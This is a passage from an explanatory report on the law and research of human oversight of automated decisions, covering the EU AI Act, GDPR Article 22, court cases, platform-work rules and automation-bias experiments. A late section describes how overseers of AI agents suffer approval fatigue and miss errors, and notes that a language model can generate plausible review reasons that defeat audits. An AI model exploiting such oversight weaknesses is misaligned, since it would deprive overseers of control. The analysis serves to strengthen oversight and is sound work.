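Critics worry that Article 14 lets companies shift blame to the people who use their systems. The provider writes the instructions and lists the oversight measures, so when the ranking turns out to be discriminatory, the provider can ask why the recruiter did not override it. Andrews notes in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that if a system causes harm, it will matter how far the person followed the instructions. The requirement to keep overseers "aware" of automation bias could also allow a company to put a warning on the screen and then treat over-reliance as the recruiter's personal failing.

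Victoria McClune argues in *AI's human in the loop means you* (2026) that the Act requires a person who can override the system, but that nobody says who that person is and the systems penalise them for doing the job. Some companies have dismissed experienced staff and rehired them as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them. McClune's evidence of a penalty is weaker, since it includes AI models responding badly to frustrated users, which is different from an employer punishing a recruiter. But a contractor who depends on having their contract renewed has an obvious reason not to halt the system.

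In the Act's defence, its duties fall on identifiable companies. The provider must make oversight possible, and the deployer must choose suitable people and support them. Without these rules, the software company could blame the chain for careless use, the chain could blame the software, and an authority might have no clear breach to pursue against either. The fines for breaching these duties are aimed at the companies, so an authority could not fine the recruiter, as an employee, for missing a pattern. This answers the criticism well as far as fines are concerned, but it does less for a recruiter whose employer starts disciplinary proceedings, because the Act does not prevent a company from blaming its own staff.

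Overseers may also be bad at the job. Johannes Walter, a researcher whom Andrews quotes, says that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea". Some overseers trust the system too much, which is called automation bias, and others reject good advice because they distrust it. Walter points out that there is little research on how to train even judges to use advice from AI.

In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2023 while the Act was still a draft, Oxford legal scholar Johann Laux argued that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives, and that the draft gave little guidance on making their work effective. Democracies deal with fallible officials partly by building institutions that do not depend on trusting any one of them, and Laux proposed applying the same principle to the people who oversee AI.

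In the supermarket chain, institutional distrust might mean that recruiters give written reasons whether they accept or reject a ranking, that someone outside the personnel department regularly checks a sample, and that two people can together order a halt that a manager cannot reverse alone. These measures would protect applicants from a careless recruiter and keep a careful recruiter from having to confront a manager alone. Article 26(3) lets the chain decide which of these measures, if any, to adopt.

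## When does human involvement count in law, and is the reviewer protected?

EU law has had a test for token human review since 2018, before the AI Act. The test comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The automatic refusal of an online loan application is a standard example.

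An organisation may take such an automated decision only if it needs to for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must include its own safeguards.

Human intervention after an automated decision is therefore a safeguard, while human involvement beforehand takes the decision outside Article 22 altogether, because it is no longer *solely* automated. This gives companies a reason to add a reviewer, but also a reason to keep the review as quick and cheap as possible.

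### What regulators expect of a reviewer

In guidelines revised in February 2018, Europe's privacy regulators warned that a company cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have "the authority and competence to change the decision" and must consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the system's results without any real influence on them, the decision still counts as automated.

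The supermarket recruiter who may move applicants up the ranking probably has the required authority. But a recruiter with 400 CVs to review in a four-hour morning has 36 seconds for each, so it is hard to claim that they considered all the relevant data. The benefits office's software puts a claim on hold before the officer opens the file, and several weeks without housing support could well be a significant effect. The hold itself might then be a solely automated decision, however carefully the officer reviews it later, and the office would need a law that authorises it.

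The guidelines don't bind courts, and the authority they describe covers individual decisions, not the use of the system as a whole.

A reviewer may also have formal authority but not use it. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists several false assumptions about oversight, including the belief that operators have authority to decide. Operators may fear overriding a recommendation that later proves correct, or feel unqualified to challenge it. The EDPS thinks an organisation should presume that a process is automated when operators rely heavily on the system's recommendations. It offers this as practical advice, not as an interpretation of the law.

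One of its examples is the algorithm that the British exams regulator Ofqual used to standardise grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

### The credit score that was already a decision

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice considered a case in which one company produced a score and another acted on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender negative information about a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. The applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had reached the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

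The Court disagreed. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that had referred the case found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The judges were also worried about a gap in protection, because if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation that only SCHUFA could give.

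SCHUFA matters for human reviewers because the Court looked at how lenders used the score in practice. A bank's rules may let a loan officer ignore a low score, but if officers almost never do, that discretion will not help the bank much. The Court did not say how often a lender must follow the score to rely on it "strongly". A lender that follows it in 99% of cases presumably does, but it is hard to say the same of one that follows it in 75%, particularly if its officers also look at payslips and bank statements.

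A later ruling makes such arrangements easier to examine. In February 2025, the Court decided a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. It held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must show the disputed material to a court or regulator, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

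### Uber and Ola

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the role of Uber's human reviewers. Uber had dismissed several drivers from Britain and Portugal after its software flagged suspected fraud. The company said employees in its risk team had investigated and that two of them had to agree before it permanently closed an account. A lower court had accepted this in 2021 and found that the decisions were not solely automated.

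The appeal court reversed that finding, concluding that the employees' part in the decisions was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before dismissing them. A second person's approval adds little if neither person knows enough to disagree. The AI Act's two-person check for biometric matches at least requires both people to have competence, training and authority.

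The case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, concerned less visible decisions. The lower court had already found that Ola deducted money from drivers for supposedly invalid rides without human intervention. The appeal court also treated Ola's use of fraud-probability scores and earnings profiles to allocate work as automated decision-making, so drivers had a right to know how it worked. A driver who gets fewer good rides receives no dismissal letter and may not realise there is a decision for a human to review.

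Uber later received a much larger penalty in a simpler case. On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined it €824,990,000 because its software had deactivated drivers' accounts by itself between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the software deactivated accounts temporarily for suspected fraud or poor customer reviews, and permanently for persistently poor reviews. Uber had also failed to inform drivers sufficiently about these decisions. The case began with a collective complaint to the French regulator in 2020, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026).

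*Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) puts the fine at about 46% of the legal maximum and notes that the GDPR does not prohibit scoring or deactivating drivers. According to the regulator, Uber broke the rule because no person assessed the case before the driver lost the income. Monique Verdier, the regulator's deputy chair, said the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being". That is a lower standard than the 2018 guidelines set, since someone can look at a decision without being able to change it. The regulator didn't need to go further, because there was no reviewer whose authority it could test. The regulator says Uber has since stopped the practice. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

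### A proposed change to Article 22

The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 on 19 November 2025, as part of a package of changes to digital law that the European Parliament tracks in *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The new wording would let an organisation take significant decisions by purely automated means whenever one of the existing exceptions applied. The organisation could also rely on the contract exception even if a person could take the same decision. The campaign group EDRi objects in *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that this moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

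This would probably make token reviewers less common, because a lender confident that the contract exception applied would not need to pretend that a person had made the decision. It would also remove one reason to employ real reviewers. The Commission's proposal kept the right to human intervention after the decision, so human review would depend more on people who know that they can complain.

The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks with the European Parliament come next. The current Article 22 applies until the Council and the Parliament agree on a replacement.

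### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain changed its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Act doesn't define "meaningful" any further or mention the reviewer's authority, but it lets a minister make regulations on which kinds of involvement count.

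The Act also loosened the prohibition. Organisations may now take most significant decisions without a human if they inform the person, let them respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The definition of meaningful involvement now mainly determines who gets these safeguards, since a person whose case received "meaningful" human review is not entitled to them under these provisions.

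Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" (quoted in Crick). The committee wanted a reviewer to be informed and independent enough to form an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act.

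Crick's addition matters because an experienced caseworker might study a file, independently conclude that the software is wrong, and then find that only a regional manager can change the result. This caseworker would satisfy the committee's condition as Crick reports it, at least if "independent" refers to the caseworker's judgement and not their position, but the claimant would gain nothing from the review.

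The committee's report has no legal force. The government had two months to reply, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says the deadline passed without any commitments. A minister could put most of the committee's test, and Crick's addition, into regulations under the 2025 Act without waiting for the AI Bill the committee wants.

### American definitions that mention authority

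Some American rules are more explicit. New York's law on automated decisions by state agencies, signed in December 2024, defined meaningful human review as review and control by people who understand the system's risks and limits, are trained to use it, and have the authority to intervene and to approve, deny or modify its decisions. As signed, the law barred agencies from using such systems without this review in several areas, including public benefits. It also required an agency to stop using a system if an assessment found that its results were discriminatory or biased.

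That last provision would have suited the benefits office because it made evidence of a pattern grounds for halting the whole system. But the legislature amended the law in early 2025, and it now seems to focus on disclosing software used for employment decisions and keeping an inventory of the state's AI systems. The original definition may be more useful as a model for other legislatures than as a description of what New York agencies must do.

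California's privacy regulator finished its rules on automated decisions in September 2025. They apply to companies that use personal information to make significant decisions about people, for example on jobs, housing or loans. Human involvement counts only if the person:

- knows how to interpret the system's output and use it to make the decision;
- reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information; and
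- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If any of these conditions is missing, the company counts as using automated decision-making technology and must meet duties such as giving notice and, in many cases, letting people opt out. Companies that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The third condition makes binding roughly what European regulators have only put into guidance. Like Article 22, though, it treats authority as something a company can grant to avoid other duties. It gives the reviewer no claim against an employer who takes that authority away.

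A separate California law on health insurance, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make those decisions, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The law doesn't stop software from approving care, so insurers can still automate approvals for speed and concentrate their clinicians on decisions that could hurt a patient.

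Even this rule depends on what the clinician actually does. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed off on more than 300,000 denials in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the process sped up payment for routine claims. A licensed physician formally made each decision, but under the California law a regulator could question whether anyone can consider a patient's history in about a second.

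### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 goes further than any of these rules because it protects the reviewer. It covers companies that organise work through an app or website, such as food delivery and ride-hailing services. About 43 million people in the EU work this way, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

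Article 10 of the directive requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee their automated systems effectively. These staff must have the competence, training and authority to do the job, expressly including the authority to override automated decisions. They must also be protected from dismissal or its equivalent, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment for exercising their functions. Article 26 of the AI Act requires competence, training and authority in similar words but does not include this protection.

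A delivery platform might use software to check couriers' identities with a selfie at the start of each shift, flag any mismatch as a possible shared account, and recommend suspension. An overseer notices that most mismatches come from couriers who start after dark, and rejects forty of these recommendations in a week. The operations manager, who has a target for reducing fraud, wants to discipline the overseer for being too lenient. National law that follows the directive prohibits the manager from doing so merely because the overseer overrode the software.

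The software could not lawfully suspend the couriers by itself, because a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, and any other decision that does equivalent harm. This rule has no exception for contracts or consent, so it is stricter than Article 22 of the GDPR. Workers can also obtain an explanation of decisions that an automated system made or supported, and must receive written reasons for the most serious ones. If they ask for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply.

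The directive also addresses the system as a whole. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how individual decisions affect workers, with workers' representatives involved. If the oversight or evaluation reveals a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed workers' rights, the platform must take steps to prevent such decisions in future, including, if appropriate, modifying the system or discontinuing its use. The overseer's forty rejected suspensions could therefore lead to the end of the selfie check, if someone includes them in the evaluation.

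The overseer still can't discontinue the system. The duty to modify or discontinue it falls on the platform, which decides what is appropriate. An overseer who disabled the selfie check for everyone one evening might also have trouble showing that doing so was part of their function. The protection is clearest for overrides, and an overseer who wanted to suspend the system would be safer with a written job description that included suspending it.

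The strength of the protection is also uncertain. The directive doesn't specify whether an overseer's dismissal must be void or whether compensation is enough, so an overseer who wins a case might get the job back in one country but only money in another. The directive has detailed rules on proof for workers who say a platform dismissed them for using their rights, but these seem to be written for couriers and drivers, not office staff. National legislators will need to settle both the remedy and the rules on proof for overseers.

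EU law already provides this kind of protection in another role. Under the GDPR, an employer may not dismiss or penalise its data protection officer, who advises it on privacy and monitors its compliance, for doing that job. This officer has no general power to overrule decisions. The reviewer under Article 22 is supposed to have that power but gets no special protection. This is odd, because overruling a manager's software is more likely to cause trouble than advising on it.

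| Rule | What the reviewer must have | If the reviewer lacks it | Specific job protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the 2018 guidelines | Authority and competence to change the decision | The decision is automated and needs an exception | No |
| UK Act of 2025 | "Meaningful" involvement, with no express mention of authority | The decision is automated and the safeguards apply | No |
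| New York law, as signed in 2024 | Understanding, training and authority to change the decision | The agency may not use the system in the areas covered | No |
| California privacy rules | Ability to interpret the output, a real analysis and authority to change the decision | The company must follow the rules on automated decisions | No |
| California health insurance law | A clinical licence and competence in the issue | The insurer breaks the law | No |
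| Platform Work Directive | Competence, training and authority to override | The platform breaks national law, once the state has adopted it | Yes |

### Four countries met the deadline

The directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which governments had to have in place by 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). About ten other states had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had carried out parts of the directive, while Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers. Such laws help couriers but don't protect the person who overrides a courier's suspension.

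The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch counted three states, not including Lithuania, that had transposed the EU Platform Work Directive. Eight governments, including Germany's and Denmark's, had not published a draft. On 25 September, Germany's upper house asked the federal government for a bill (Eurofound, *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive*, 2026). The French labour minister had said France would be late.

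Lobbying over the directive has been heavy. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) accuses platforms of trying to dilute, delay or distort it, and has written a manual to help unions resist. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, reports that unions also fear some governments will weaken existing labour law when they implement the directive. Protection for overseers could easily be overlooked, because most of the dispute concerns whether couriers are employees, and overseers have no obvious lobby of their own.

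On deadline day the Commission urged states to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The Commission can also take governments that miss the deadline to the EU Court of Justice, which can fine them. Simet and Bacciarelli point out that the court fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay over another directive. That was the whistleblower directive, which the AI Act relies on to protect people who report infringements, so overseers have waited for late national laws before.

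Until Germany implements the directive, an overseer at a private platform there generally can't rely on it against the employer, because an unimplemented directive does not impose duties directly on private companies. German courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and someone who loses out might be able to sue the state for damages. Neither would give much confidence to an employee deciding whether to reject forty suspensions. Couriers are somewhat better off, since Article 22 of the GDPR applies directly in every member state.

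### What would prove that the authority is real?

A company can easily write "authority to override" into a job description, so regulators and courts need other evidence of human involvement. In the Uber case, the appeal court expected the company to show that its reviewers had done something meaningful. It seems right to put this burden on the company, because a dismissed driver cannot see what the risk team did.

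A regulator can start with the override rate, which is the share of the system's outputs that reviewers reject. If the selfie check recommends 5,000 suspensions in a year and reviewers reject none, the regulator has good reason to doubt that they can reject any. A rate of 2%, or 100 rejections, is harder to interpret. The reviewers did their job perfectly if the software was wrong in exactly those 100 cases, but they missed at least 900 errors if it was wrong in 1,000. The rate therefore means little until someone independent re-examines a sample of the files and estimates how often the software was wrong.

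A high override rate can also mislead. Overseers may reject good recommendations because they dislike the software, or because a manager has set a minimum number of overrides to impress the regulator. They may also be free to override only the decisions that matter little to the company. For example, a platform could let its staff reverse hundreds of one-hour suspensions but require a director's approval to reverse any permanent one. A company-wide rate would hide this difference unless it were broken down into minor and serious decisions.

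Successful appeals provide a rough check on the first review. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, cited by Simet and Bacciarelli, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. If a European platform's overseers approved 98% of suspensions and half of the suspended couriers later won their jobs back, the first review would look very weak. But people with good cases are more likely to appeal, so the share of successful appeals overstates how often the original decisions were wrong. A low number of appeals may only mean that couriers have given up and joined another app.

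Time per case works better as evidence against a company than in its favour. If a file takes three minutes to read and the average review lasts ten seconds, most reviews can't have been real, whatever the reviewer's formal duties. A long average proves much less, because the software may count time when the file is open but the reviewer is away. Averages also hide variation, since a reviewer may reasonably spend five seconds on an obvious case and half an hour on a difficult one. If a regulator set a minimum time, reviewers would probably just wait until it had passed before approving.

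Written records can show what the reviewer saw and why they agreed or disagreed. They are most convincing when the reasons mention something that wasn't in the system's output, such as a phone call to the courier. But standard phrases are easy to paste, and a language model can now produce a different, plausible reason for each of 5,000 files. An inspector should therefore pick a few cases and ask the reviewer to explain them without the notes.

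Records of disagreements are probably the most revealing. An inspector could check whether overrides took effect immediately or waited for a manager's approval, how often managers reversed them, and whether the overseers who made them later lost shifts, bonuses or contracts. If there are no overrides, the company could insert deliberately wrong recommendations, with safeguards so that no courier loses work, and see whether overseers reject them and whether the rejections stand. This tests both the overseers' attention and their authority, so a failure needs a follow-up conversation to find out which was missing. Reprisals are harder to detect from numbers alone, because a platform with ten overseers may have only one or two serious disputes a year, and an overseer whose contract was allowed to expire will appear in the records as ordinary staff turnover.

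## Do human reviewers stop faulty systems, and who is blamed when they do not?

Human reviewers catch some of an AI system's mistakes but miss many others, and they often fail to notice when the whole system has stopped working. In a randomised trial, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues gave 48 physicians an AI aid that became steadily less reliable (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, npj Digital Medicine, 2026).

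Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. For each sound, a computer showed a recommendation from a system that had supposedly been 96% accurate in validation. The researchers had edited the recommendations by hand so that nine of the first ten were right, six of the second ten, five of the third ten, and none of the last ten. In the last block, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something had broken.

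In the first block, the physicians were right 81% of the time, although they would have scored 90% by accepting every AI recommendation. By the last block, they were right 58% of the time. From the second block on, they did better than the AI alone, so they were catching some of its mistakes. But they did worse than physicians working without its advice.

Since there were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in the last block, a physician could be right only by rejecting its recommendation. The physicians therefore rejected 58% of the recommendations and accepted 42%. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Even if those 18 had rejected every recommendation in the last block, the other 30 must have rejected more than three in ten on average without realising that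 the system had become less reliable.

Half of the physicians had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, a technique called cognitive forcing that is meant to keep people thinking for themselves. It did not improve accuracy overall, and in the last block this group was right 52% of the time, against 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. The cognitive-forcing group's initial answers stayed about as accurate throughout, but their confidence in those answers fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. The researchers tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy made the physicians doubt themselves instead of the AI.

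The trial has several limits. Eighteen of the "physicians" were final-year medical students, though experience didn't change the results. Participants judged sounds in a quiet room, without a patient or any other clinical information. The blocks always came in the same order, which may have affected the results. The mismatched pictures also make it hard to say what caused the poor performance in the last block. Few real systems go from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases, and a slower failure might be even harder to notice, especially for a physician short of time.

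### Green's critique and the experiments that followed

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021), an influential critique of human review, examined 41 policies, including laws, bills and guidance documents. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, fourteen emphasised human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

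Green argued that all three approaches assume an ability to oversee algorithms that most people don't have. Bans on solely automated decisions, such as the GDPR's, can encourage token review. Reviewers with real discretion often use it badly. London police judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges using risk scores, by contrast, frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explanations meant to make review "meaningful" can lead people to trust an algorithm's output more even when it is wrong.

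Green's second objection was that human review makes bad systems look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence under appeal because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But there is no reason to use a score unless it may change some sentences, and in that case its accuracy matters and a judge's discretion is a poor substitute for accuracy.

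Later experiments mostly support Green's first objection. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. The participants followed a discriminatory AI as often as a fair one. According to the EU Policy Lab (2025), the fair AI reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it. An employer that wants fairer decisions should therefore start by choosing a fairer system.

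In a University of Washington experiment, participants chose three of five job candidates to interview, and their choices mirrored the racial bias that the researchers had built into a simulated AI's suggestions, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. One possible remedy reduced the bias by 13%.

Automation bias can lead a person to fail to act because the machine gave no alert, or to follow its advice despite evidence that the advice is wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured the second kind of mistake in 27 radiologists reading mammograms. When the suggested category was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from about 80% to 20%, and that of very experienced readers from 82% to 46%. The suggestions came from a simulated system and were wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases, so the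 figures don't show how often radiologists make such mistakes in practice.

Reviewers can also ignore good advice. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, an AI identified every severe case of aortic stenosis, a heart-valve disease, while cardiologists working alone had misdiagnosed about a fifth of them. The AI's help changed the cardiologists' reports little, especially those of the most experienced. As a group, the cardiologists worked faster with it and agreed with each other more often.

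Human review sometimes improves results. Green noted that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a risk tool's errors. Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud accused people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes they often no longer checked, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds if they didn't reply. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit later found 93% of its fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% when a human reviewer was involved. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but review probably spared many people a false accusation, even though nearly half of the reviewed accusations were still wrong.

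Reviewers may fail because of their working conditions as well as their own judgement. The EDPS lists twelve mistaken assumptions, one of which is that operators have a workable way to override decisions. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy caseloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. Another assumption on the list is that operators will have the right intentions. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent welfare recipients automated debt notices, many employees processed notices without a proper review because managers had set volume targets.

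Such cases weaken the comparison with the heart-sound trial, because better eyesight or training would not have helped an adviser whose manager forbade changes. An experiment on attention can't show how reviewers would perform if their managers wanted them to disagree with the system.

### Overseeing agents

People overseeing an AI agent have much more to check than a single score, because the agent may search files, write code and send messages before it gives a final answer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. People who approve one action after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assuming that code is correct because it passes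 its tests.

Mitchell and colleagues also expect overseers to lose skills over time. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an irony of automation in 1983: operators get less practice as machines do more, so they are least prepared when the machines fail. Agents might make this worse if developers train new models on the approvals of inattentive users, because the models could learn from mistakes that nobody caught.

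The evidence on attention is stronger than the evidence on long-term loss of skill, at least for agents. In user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people who checked a detailed log of an agent's actions missed small but important errors. However, most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), and researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI at work. A study lasting a few hours cannot show whether programmers lose skill after years of approving an agent's code.

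Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add deliberate pauses and displays that help people regain their understanding of what an agent is doing. Employers would rotate overseers, teach them to recognise fatigue and have them regularly practise the underlying task. Employers would also have to accept slower work, although they often use agents for speed.

### When does review reduce errors?

Whether human review is worthwhile depends on how often the system is wrong and how often the reviewer wrongly overrules it. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer who corrects 40% of the wrong decisions removes 20 errors, but if the reviewer also reverses 3% of the 950 correct ones, that adds 28.5. The total rises from 50 errors to 58.5, even though the reviewer corrects wrong decisions at a much higher rate than they reverse correct ones.

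In general, let *e* be the share of decisions the system gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly reverses. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*c* × *e* > *w* × (1 − *e*).

In the example, the left side is 0.02 and the right side is 0.0285. With the other numbers unchanged, review would break even if the reviewer corrected 57% of errors, if the reviewer wrongly reversed only about 2.1% of correct decisions, or if the system was wrong about 7% of the time.

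| Situation | Errors before review | Corrected | Added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 50 | 20 | 28.5 | 58.5 |
| Reviewer corrects 60% of errors | 50 | 30 | 28.5 | 48.5 |
| Reviewer wrongly reverses only 1% | 50 | 20 | 9.5 | 39.5 |
| System makes 200 errors | 200 | 80 | 24 | 144 |
| Reviewer sees only 200 doubtful cases, which contain 40 of the 50 errors | 50 | 16 | 4.8 | 38.8 |

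The last row shows the value of choosing which cases to review. The reviewer is no more skilled than in the original example, but sees fewer correct decisions and so has fewer chances to wrongly overturn one. With only a fifth of the cases to read, the reviewer could also spend longer on each. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, similarly emphasises that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, though it did not test how well reviewers performed. However, the ten errors outside the doubtful group go unchecked. For example, the benefits office's fraud score might be completely confident but wrong about people who had recently moved house, and those errors would never reach a reviewer.

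Some errors also do more harm than others. In the original example, review would still be worthwhile if each error it corrected was at least 1.43 times as harmful as each error it added, ignoring the reviewer's salary. This could easily be true if the corrected errors would have led to evictions and the added ones were modest overpayments.

An office can estimate *c* with the same planted errors that can expose token review. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) recommends such a test and thresholds at which the machine must defer to a person. To estimate *w*, the office should also plant correct decisions that look suspicious. Otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

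Comparing a reviewed system only with the same system unreviewed can be misleading. If a system got 930 of 1,000 decisions wrong, roughly as Michigan's did, the reviewer in the example would reduce the errors to about 560. Review would look very successful, even though the office ought to switch the system off. Schlicker and colleagues suggest two possible tests: people using the AI should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people without it. The second test would expose a system like Michigan's, provided that somebody measured how well staff did without it.

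### Other reasons to keep a reviewer

Correcting errors is only one of nine roles that Crootof and colleagues identify for a person in the loop. Besides justifying, dignifying and answering for decisions, as mentioned earlier, a person may slow a process down, connect it to the people who use it, or preserve a job. A person may also merely "stand in" as a sign that somebody has done something about the risks. The remaining role is resilience, which includes stopping the whole system in an emergency.

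Reducing errors may not be the only goal. A legislature could knowingly accept 8.5 extra errors per 1,000 decisions so that everyone who loses a benefit can speak to a person. Slowness can also be useful, since a system that needs approval for each payment cannot empty an account in a second.

Several of the other roles still depend on the reviewer's competence, however. A reviewer who doesn't understand why a system refused a claim can only invent a justification. A claimant may feel no more respected when a person spends ten seconds on the file than when a computer decides alone. Crootof and colleagues accept much of this, and they mainly advise lawmakers to decide what a human reviewer should do before requiring one. If the purpose is to protect the claimant's dignity, a short conversation may achieve more than a second look at the score.

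### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a person who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over the system. Blaming this person protects the reputation of the technology and of those who designed, bought or managed it. Nobody has to plan this, because investigators and journalists naturally look first at whoever was nearest to the accident.

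Green describes how Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong, in the first known arrest of its kind in the United States. Representatives of the three technology companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department used it almost exclusively on Black suspects, although such systems were known to be less accurate for Black faces.

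The detective was partly to blame, because a match from such an unreliable system needed independent evidence. But the detective hadn't chosen the system or decided that a department in a largely Black city should rely on it. Disciplining two officers did not change those decisions, so the next officer would use the same tool.

Overseers can face blame whichever way they decide. Nanda Min Htin, a lawyer writing in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology's online Digest, gives the example of social workers who use predictive algorithms. Critics can say they ignored the data if they override a low risk score and remove a child needlessly, or if they override a high score and the child comes to harm. If they follow a biased score, they can be blamed for enforcing the bias. Chiodo and colleagues warn against making scapegoats of people in the loop, since many failures come from technical design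 choices outside their control.

### Tying fault to real control

People harmed by someone's mistake usually seek compensation by claiming negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* starts from a formula by the American judge Learned Hand. A person is negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. For example, a 2% chance of a €1 million loss is an expected loss of €20,000, so it would be negligent to skip a €10,000 check that would remove that risk.

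The formula gives odd results for a human reviewer. A hospital may buy an AI system because it detects patterns in scans that doctors cannot see. If a doctor is then asked to verify those patterns, *B* is practically infinite, because no amount of effort would be enough. A court might therefore find that nobody was negligent, or it might decide with hindsight that the doctor should somehow have noticed the error.

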